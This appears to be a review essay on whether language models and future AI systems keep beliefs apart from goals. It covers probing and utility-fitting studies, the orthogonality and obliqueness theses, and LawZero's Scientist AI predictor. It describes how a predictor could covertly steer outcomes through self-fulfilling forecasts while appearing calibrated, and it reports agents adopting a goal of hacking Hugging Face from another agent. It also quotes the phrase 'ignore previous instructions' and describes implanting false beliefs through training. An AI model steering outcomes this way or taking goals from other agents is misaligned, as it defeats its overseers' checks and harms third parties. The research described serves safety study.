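I = Σ_s q(s) max_b g(s, b) − max_b Σ_s q(s) g(s, b).

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in square A and a 40% chance that it is in square B. Going up is worth 10 from A and 0 from B, going right is worth 0 from A and 10 from B, and going left is worth 3 from either. Given the agent's belief, the best move is up, which is worth 6 on average. If the agent goes left instead, it gets 3, so the belief-action gap is 3. An agent that knew its position would always get 10, so perfect information is worth another 4.

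Okcu and colleagues found these averages over all the decisions:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though the belief had become less certain, as its higher entropy shows. The gap also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 in states that the probes had not seen in training. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can improve the step from belief to action without making the belief more certain.

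### What the division takes for granted

That conclusion depends on how the researchers obtained the beliefs and values. They trained the probes to predict the true state, which assumes that the model has no consistent misconceptions. Suppose the model always believed it was one square to the left of its true position. Its activations would still differ from square to square, so a probe could learn to identify the correct square. If the model then walked into a wall because of its false belief, the researchers would count this as a failure to act on a true belief.

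The rise in entropy may also reflect which tokens the probes read. The most likely decoded position was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% of the time afterwards. But the grid was still in the prompt, so the model could still use it. The probes read only the last three tokens before the move, which may encode less about the surroundings because they encode more about what to do next. Arghal and colleagues found such a shift in their own experiment, where decoded maps became less accurate after reasoning while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

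The fitted values raise a different problem, because they are estimated from the same moves they help explain. The better they fit those moves, the smaller the belief-action gap tends to be, whether or not the model has stable preferences. In new states, the values predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the values described the model better, rather than because the model became more consistent.

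The two halves of the method also rest on conflicting assumptions. The value fit uses the true state and the true result of every move, as if the model knew both, but the regret formula treats the model as unsure of its state. If the model avoided a corridor because it wrongly thought a wall blocked it, the fit would give the corridor a low value, just as an observer could mistake the commuter's false belief about the bridge for a dislike of it.

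Finally, the beliefs and values both come from activations at the same tokens. This hardly restricts the values. Each state has 8,640 activations and the grid has only 142 valid states, so a weighted sum of activations could give those states almost any values. The method also doesn't stop the value estimate from relying on the same activations that carry the model's position. It assumes that beliefs and values are separate quantities and estimates each of them, so it can't show that the model stores them separately.

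As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the best possible moves instead of the model's own. In a related four-room grid, this raised prediction accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They take this as evidence that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the model's behaviour shows. But the best move follows from the model's position and the layout, so a network that encoded its position but had no preference for reaching the goal might pass the same test.

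Some of their other evidence does not depend on fitted values. They stopped the model at many points in its reasoning, asked which move it preferred, and separately asked six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. The preferred move usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with any of the six answers becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. So a false belief about its immediate surroundings does not explain most of these changes. But the questions did not cover the length of each route, and a mistake about that could also make a bad move look good.

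### Redirecting the agent

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of about 60% to 67%, and the prompt's original move only 13% to 17%. When they instead added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if its original preference was below 70%, and still switched in 62.5% of cases if that preference was at least 95%.

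Editing activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues chose a set of activations that they could use to predict how decided the model was. Pushing these in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. They caution that other edits might succeed.

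These interventions test whether the model's move can be controlled, not whether its beliefs can be separated from its values. If inserting "the correct move is left" changes the move, the change doesn't show whether the model now has a different belief about the grid or a different goal. Transplanted reasoning may change both, since it can describe another position as well as recommend a move. A sharper test would insert only a false fact, such as that the door is open, and check whether the model still pursued the same goal by a route that would make sense if the fact were true.

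### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Other researchers have started from preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They described each outcome x by an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

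Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this description more closely, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from activations, and they did so more accurately in larger models.

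Mazeika and colleagues then tested how the models valued uncertain prospects. Some had stated odds, such as a 50% chance of $100. For others, the model had to judge the odds itself. For example, "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" covers several possible candidates, some likelier to win than others. In larger models, the utility of both kinds of prospect was closer to the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their odds.

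In principle, prospects with stated odds and prospects without them could together reveal a belief. Suppose choices with stated odds show that a model values one candidate's victory at 4, another's at 8, and a victory by one or the other at 7. The model must then assign the second candidate 75% of their combined chance of winning, since 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7. This calculation uses Jeffrey's rule for the value of an event, and the stated odds supply data that his ranking lacks. The method works only if the model takes the stated odds at face value.

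A utility fitted to such choices may predict little of what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of their remaining choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Judges preferred texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly over texts written for one it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons, so they had room to improve.

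Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not motivate the models. The models' beliefs could also explain the results, because an expected-utility maximizer works harder for a prize only if it thinks effort will help win it. A model that thought the sponsor was fictional would write equally well for any outcome, whatever it preferred. The models wrote worse texts for a harmful cause than for no cause, so they did not ignore the sponsor altogether. But training to avoid helping with harmful projects could produce that effect even if they doubted the offer.

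How coherent a model's preferences appear can also depend on how researchers ask about them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The models' answers did not fit this rule, and no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. These were judgements on someone else's behalf, so they do not contradict the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found in the models' own choices.

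### A preference that also tracks truth

The strongest evidence for a preference inside a language model comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They let two models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

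In Gemma, pushing the activations for one task along the probe's direction and those for the other task the opposite way also controlled the choice. The model chose a given task about 99% of the time when the push favoured it and about 1% of the time when the push favoured the other. The same kind of push did not control choices in Qwen. When Gemma was told to play an evil character, the probe rated harmful tasks above harmless ones, in line with the character's tastes.

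The direction responds to whether statements are true as well as to tasks. It separated true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues count this as a success, since a helpful assistant should prefer saying true things. But the direction might instead mix judgements of value with judgements of truth. They cite an earlier study by Yi-Long Lu, Jiajun Song and Wei Wang, who found a single direction in another Qwen model that controlled both kinds of judgement.

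If one direction represents both preferences and beliefs, an engineer who used it to change a model's preferences could also change its beliefs. Researchers could test this by pushing the activations along Gilg and colleagues' direction while asking the model plain factual questions. If its preferences changed and its answers did not, the direction would pass the independence test that the marker in the five-row table fails.

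### One belief behind many decisions

A model's behaviour can show whether it uses the same belief when pursuing different goals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and experiments with unknown results. For each case, they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide under various payoffs. They tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers.

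For a yes-or-no decision, the probability p of a yes had to follow

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β log(z ÷ (1 − z)),

where α and β are constants for each question and β is positive. A stronger belief must therefore always make a yes more likely. In the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. Given two cases, it usually ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time. A second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

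Some questions described the same payoffs in different words. Acting whenever the probability is above one third is the same as treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accepting a bet that wins two points for every point risked. A model that gives a patient a 25% chance of kidney disease should therefore answer no under all three descriptions. If a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 20% and the model should answer yes. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to answer yes when the same choice was presented as a bet.

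This resembles the test of changing an agent's goal and checking that it responds correctly. The capable models did fairly well, and Smolin and Wilder could predict decisions in an area they had left out when fitting their model. As before, passing is only indirect evidence that the belief is a separate variable inside the network.

The probability a model reports is a good but imperfect guide to this belief. In the best models, one reported probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applied a stricter test to medical decisions. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of being ill, but the ones it chooses to treat are ill more often than the rest. The model must then be using information that its reported probability doesn't reflect. Many models failed this test, though the strongest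 failed only slightly.

A belief may also belong to one run of a model rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An observer who takes a belief from one run and a preference from another may therefore combine two states that never occurred together.

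### Changing one side and measuring the other

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested most directly whether beliefs and preferences change independently, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave four models medical cases and asked each model for the probability of illness. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they worked out how heavily each model seemed to weigh the harm of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

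They then changed one side at a time. In some prompts they told the model which costs to use, and in others they supplied the correct probability. If beliefs and costs are separate, an observer should be able to predict the benefit of each prompt by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Yamin and colleagues compared the predicted benefits with the real ones:

| What the prompt supplied | What the prediction changed | Correlation with the real benefit |
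|---|---|---|
| Costs | Costs, to those in the prompt | 0.56 |
| Costs | Costs, to those the new decisions implied | 0.91 |
| Probability | Belief only | −0.26 |
| Probability | Belief, and costs to those the new decisions implied | 0.75 |

Telling a model which costs to use worked roughly like changing its preferences, although the models often moved only part of the way to those costs or overshot them. Supplying a probability did not work like a simple change of belief, because it also changed the costs that the models' decisions implied and made the models act as if deferring had become worse. The correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the predictions use costs fitted to the same decisions whose benefit they predict.

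Repeating a model's own probability back to it also changed the implied costs, although this added no information about the patient. With its own number in the prompt, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting made the choice implied by its estimated belief and costs in 100% of cases, up from 74.6%. The model may not have relied on that number before, in which case the original cost estimates were wrong and its preferences never changed.

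Another possible explanation is that the model takes the probability it is given as final. A doctor who defers can usually order more tests, but that is pointless if the probability in the file won't change. The model would then defer less often without caring any more or less about mistakes. The method would count this as a change in preferences, because it assigns deferral a fixed penalty and leaves out what the model expects to learn by waiting.

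*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by telling the model which utilities to use and setting tasks with a known correct probability. Researchers can then trace a bad decision to a wrong probability estimate or to poor use of the estimate. This method measures how far a model departs from the assigned beliefs and utilities, but it doesn't identify the ones the model has when nobody assigns them.

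Training can change a model's beliefs without putting a number in the prompt. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained language models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as facts. The models came to believe plausible claims even when a label on each document warned that it was false. Training can also change preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias in new situations too. Combining these methods would give a cleaner test than prompts do. For example, researchers could implant a false claim about when a museum opens, then refit the model's utilities. The model's advice about when to visit should change while its ranking of unrelated outcomes stays the same.

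## Whether capable AI systems will keep knowledge and goals apart

Researchers can edit some beliefs separately in today's networks, but they have not clearly changed a system's goal while leaving its beliefs alone. More capable systems may be different, and predictions about them rest mostly on arguments about the benefits and drawbacks of having separate parts for knowledge and goals.

The well-known orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky sets out in *Orthogonality Thesis*, holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. This is a claim about which agents are possible, so it doesn't answer whether capable AI systems will keep knowledge and goals apart. The thesis's strong form adds that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve its goal. For example, if aliens paid us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could plan how to make paperclips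 without special trouble, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips should manage just as well.

This claim is about which agents are possible, and it leaves open how they store their goals. Someone could write a second table for the tiger game, for a player who wants to meet the tiger. Each table would serve its player's goal equally well, and knowledge and goals would be entangled in both. An agent could also store its goal separately but be able to hold only certain goals. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Adapting it to want diamonds in the outside world would be hard.

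### A map or a set of habits

Suppose a courier works in a city with 1,000 junctions and 2,000 roads. She could carry a map and plan each trip, or memorize which way to turn at every junction to reach a given place.

| | Map and planning | Memorized turns |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to store for one destination | 2,000 | About 1,000 |
| Entries to store for 1,000 destinations | 2,000 | About 1 million |
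| Work at a junction | Search the map | Look up one entry |
| If the destination is new | Plan a new route | Learn about 1,000 new turns |
| If a road closes | Change one entry | Relearn every turn that relied on the road |

The main argument for separation is that knowledge remains useful when goals change. If an AI system keeps its knowledge apart from its goals, it does not have to relearn the world each time an instruction gives it a new goal, just as a courier can use the same map for every delivery.

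The main argument that capable AI systems won't keep knowledge and goals apart is based on how much computation planning takes. A fully factored AI system has a model that predicts the results of actions, a reward function that ranks those results, and a planner that searches for the best action. Engineers can replace any one of these without changing the others. But searching from scratch at every step takes a great deal of computation, so many systems store the results of planning as habits. Those habits suit the reward function used in that planning and may be useless for another.

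A system with a single goal can use even fewer resources by never learning facts that don't affect its reward, as MuZero's training allows. Full separation requires a system to also learn facts that matter only for goals it may never have. On this view, full separation makes a system more flexible but takes more resources, and there is no reason to expect it by default.

The two arguments are compatible. Both imply that systems with many goals should rely more on maps and systems with one goal more on habits. General-purpose assistants have many goals, but they may well use both maps and habits. The courier may own a map and still drive to the depot from habit. If her employer tells her to avoid toll roads, her planned routes will change at once, but her habitual ones may not. Engineers who edited the goal of an AI system that uses both would also have to find the habits left by the old goal.

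Training might favour separation even if nobody designs for it, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions when several would work. The transformer that tracked two agents with two separate beliefs supports this, since a joint belief would have needed more numbers. But that example shows two beliefs kept apart from each other, not a belief kept apart from a goal. When there is only one goal, the simplest solution may be entangled, as the five-row table is shorter than an estimator plus a planner. The factored design becomes simpler only when training varies the penalty for meeting the tiger and the quality of the agent's hearing. Even then, the network could store the belief and the goal in a scrambled form, like the unlabelled controller on the water tank.

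### The obliqueness thesis

According to the argument from computing limits, an agent with enough computing power could still separate its beliefs cleanly from its goals. "The Obliqueness Thesis" casts doubt on even that. It argues that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that converge with greater intelligence and goals that stay the same. All good enough thinkers will agree about the boiling point of water, but agents also have components that change as they think more and never settle on one answer. The thesis therefore rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view that all highly intelligent agents end up with the same goals.

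One argument for the thesis is that real agents have limited computation. Expected-utility theory allows any probabilities to be combined with any utilities, which seems to favour a clean split, but no real agent can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complex world. Agents with little intelligence tend to have inconsistent preferences, which become more consistent as intelligence grows, partly because others can exploit the inconsistencies. A commenter on the thesis objected that people often have goals they are unable to achieve. The reply was that an agent must at least be able to understand its goal, so an animal that cannot do mathematics will not value elegant proofs. That is a good reason to think that simple agents cannot have every goal, but it does not show that an agent clever enough to understand a goal must mix it with its knowledge.

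A second argument is that beliefs have free parameters too. An agent's prior, its probabilities before it sees any evidence, includes opinions that no evidence will ever test, and two agents may disagree about these forever, as they may about values. As Mr. Smith's bets showed, an observer can also double the probability assigned to some worlds and halve the worth of everything in them without changing any predicted choice. If beliefs and utilities are interchangeable in this way, and thinking changes beliefs, it would be surprising if thinking never changed utilities. Defenders of the thesis consider this one of their weaker arguments, because values and untestable opinions might both stay fixed while other beliefs change. The rescaling also shows only that an observer cannot work out an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices alone.

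Their best example of something that is neither a plain belief nor a plain value comes from logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It simulates a market where programs bet on the statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Their probabilities resemble values because they could end up almost anywhere, but they also resemble beliefs because they shift to fit the algorithm's other conclusions as it runs. A designer cannot simply set these probabilities aside at the start, because it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. However, the algorithm has no goals of its own, so a designer could add a fixed utility function and let only the estimates of what satisfies it change.

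That would work as long as the utility function kept its meaning, but a change of ontology can make that meaning unclear. An ontology is an agent's account of what exists, and a goal has to refer to something in it. Suppose an agent wants two distant bells to ring at the same moment. It then learns from relativity that observers moving at different speeds disagree about which events are simultaneous. Neither the evidence nor the old goal determines which observer's clock the agent should use.

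Some changes in ontology make it easier for an agent to keep its goals. Someone who wants a warm room can still want it after learning that heat is the motion of molecules, because the new account only adds detail. A commenter suggested that there may be a general method for translating any goal from one ontology to another, and that past failures to find one are weak evidence against it. Defenders of the thesis answer that such a method would have to measure how much each translation distorts the goal, and that the choice of measure looks like a preference.

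The bells example shows how learning can unsettle a goal, but the agent could still store that goal in a separate variable at every moment. Engineers could edit the variable successfully and later find that the edit's meaning had changed because the system had learned more physics.

### Agents assembled from separate services

Designers can also separate knowledge from goals themselves. A person making tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, can plan, and has hands to carry out the plan. A different system could supply each of these. A navigation app already plans routes with no preference about whether the driver arrives, and a doctor may act on the wishes of a patient in a coma. In an AI version, ordinary code called scaffolding would send a written goal and a description of the situation to a planner, then pass the plan to a system that can act.

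If the planner had preferences of its own, its plans would favour certain outcomes whatever goal it received. Suppose it arranges trips for 100 customers with different wishes, and two hotels would suit each of them equally well. If 90 of the plans use the same hotel, the planner may prefer it, or it may wrongly believe that customers will like it more. Giving it accurate information about both hotels should remove the bias in the second case. Some biases are fairly harmless, because they rule out certain plans without pursuing any outcome, as when an adviser never suggests breaking the law.

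But whoever supplies the knowledge in this design needs to know what it is for. Nobody can report every fact about a house, and the tea-maker needs to know where the kettle is but not how old the roof is. A good plan may also include gathering more information, which ties knowledge to the goal even more closely. Parts developed together will therefore probably work better than parts combined at will, although it is hard to say by how much.

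Knowledge and goals may also be entangled within each part. A language model used as a planner brings habits from its training, as did the agent that collected a key it had no use for. A written goal can also come from the wrong source. Levine cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got it from another AI agent, not from a human.

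### A predictor without goals

The Scientist AI project at LawZero tries to build an AI that has knowledge without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a world model that generates causal theories and a system that uses those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue more formally that such a predictor would be safe.

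The designers would first rewrite the training data to record who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source made this claim on a certain date. The record is true even though the claim is false, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Similarly, "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, rather than an order. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that this should help the predictor evaluate people's goals without adopting them.

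Training then moves the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give for this fixed set of records. Training must never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, which the researchers call consequence invariance. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of actions, including the effects of its own answers.

Separate code uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a harmful event specified by the designers, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The preference against harm is therefore in code that people can inspect.

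### Detecting a preference in the predictor

A preference can enter a model's predictions through the way training weights errors. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a classifier that gives one class double weight. Suppose 30% of patients with certain symptoms are ill. With ordinary training, the classifier should learn to answer 30%. If errors about ill patients count double, its best answer becomes 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. Researchers could detect this by comparing its answers with the share of patients who turn out to be ill.

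That check fails when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that starts at 0 and rises or falls by 1 at every step. If the predictor announces any chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the real chance. The predictor could then steer the number towards 10 while staying perfectly calibrated, by announcing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

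One proposed test uses symmetry. In this example, only the forecasts distinguish up from down, so a predictor without preferences should treat opposite positions in opposite ways. Its announced chances of a rise at 5 and −5 should add up to 100%, and at 0 it should announce 50%.

| What the predictor does | Chance of a rise at −5 | At 0 | At 5 | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards 10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
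| Steers towards 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Does not steer | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues point out that the test detects a preference for 10 but misses one for 0. They also say consequence invariance is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and they hope to guarantee it through the design of the training process. One idea is to ask the predictor only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely a rise would be if it announced 60%. If several forecasts would come true, the system could release the one that commits least about the future. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to hypothetical questions is an open problem.

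Training might also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with roughly the same training error. The other is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The theorem gives no values for these numbers, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because a serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes and training gives no signal that favors them.

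Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor that has to misjudge 100 dangerous moments in conversations with each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a single blind spot could cause all the mistakes. If one predictor in a million had that blind spot, the share of dangerous predictors would be at least one in a million. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that the share is tiny, but a failed search would not confirm it.

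A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever the world model fails to match reality, even without a hidden goal. The theorem covers only some of these cases. It measures how dangerous a predictor is by the probabilities Bayes' rule would give based on the training records, not by what would actually happen, so it applies when the predictor departs from those probabilities. If the records contain too little information about a danger, the probabilities themselves may understate it, and the theorem offers no protection. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the records would be good enough.

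### Choosing what to know

Even a predictor that favoured no outcome would have limited capacity, so somebody would have to decide which questions it should answer well, and that decision would reflect a goal. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about the harmful event. The choice of event therefore affects training, although they write that it affects only the release of answers and their own analysis. The predictor may then learn more about the harms its designers had in mind than about others, much as a controller with too little memory keeps the facts that matter most for its objective.

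This objection is right about the predictor's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the predictor has preferences about what happens. Giving more weight to some questions is different from giving more weight to some answers. The classifier that counted ill patients double was biased towards answering "ill". A predictor that trained more on medicine than on shipping would be more accurate about medicine, but its answers need not be biased on either subject. With unlimited computation, the weights on questions would make no difference as long as none were zero, because the best answer to each question would stay the same.

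In a real system, the designers' priorities would affect which errors remained, and those errors could be serious. A predictor trained mainly on biological risks might miss a financial disaster. It might also lack the knowledge needed for a new goal that someone later gave the surrounding system. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that human interests rightly shape the questions that science asks, but they want the predictor to have no stake in the answers.

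The same issue arises when two theories fit all past observations equally well. The Scientist AI then averages over both and does not seek an experiment to decide between them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that passive data often cannot show what causes what, and that laboratories whose systems explore will stay ahead. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues would let people or the surrounding code gather new information and add it to the data for a later training run.

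Someone would still have to decide which experiments were worth running. Whether to run a drug trial depends on how much the disease matters and how uncertain the predictor is. The goal would then influence which data the predictor learned from, but not how the predictor interpreted them.

Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The formal case does not yet show this. LawZero says the case addresses hidden goals in the predictor but does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of it.
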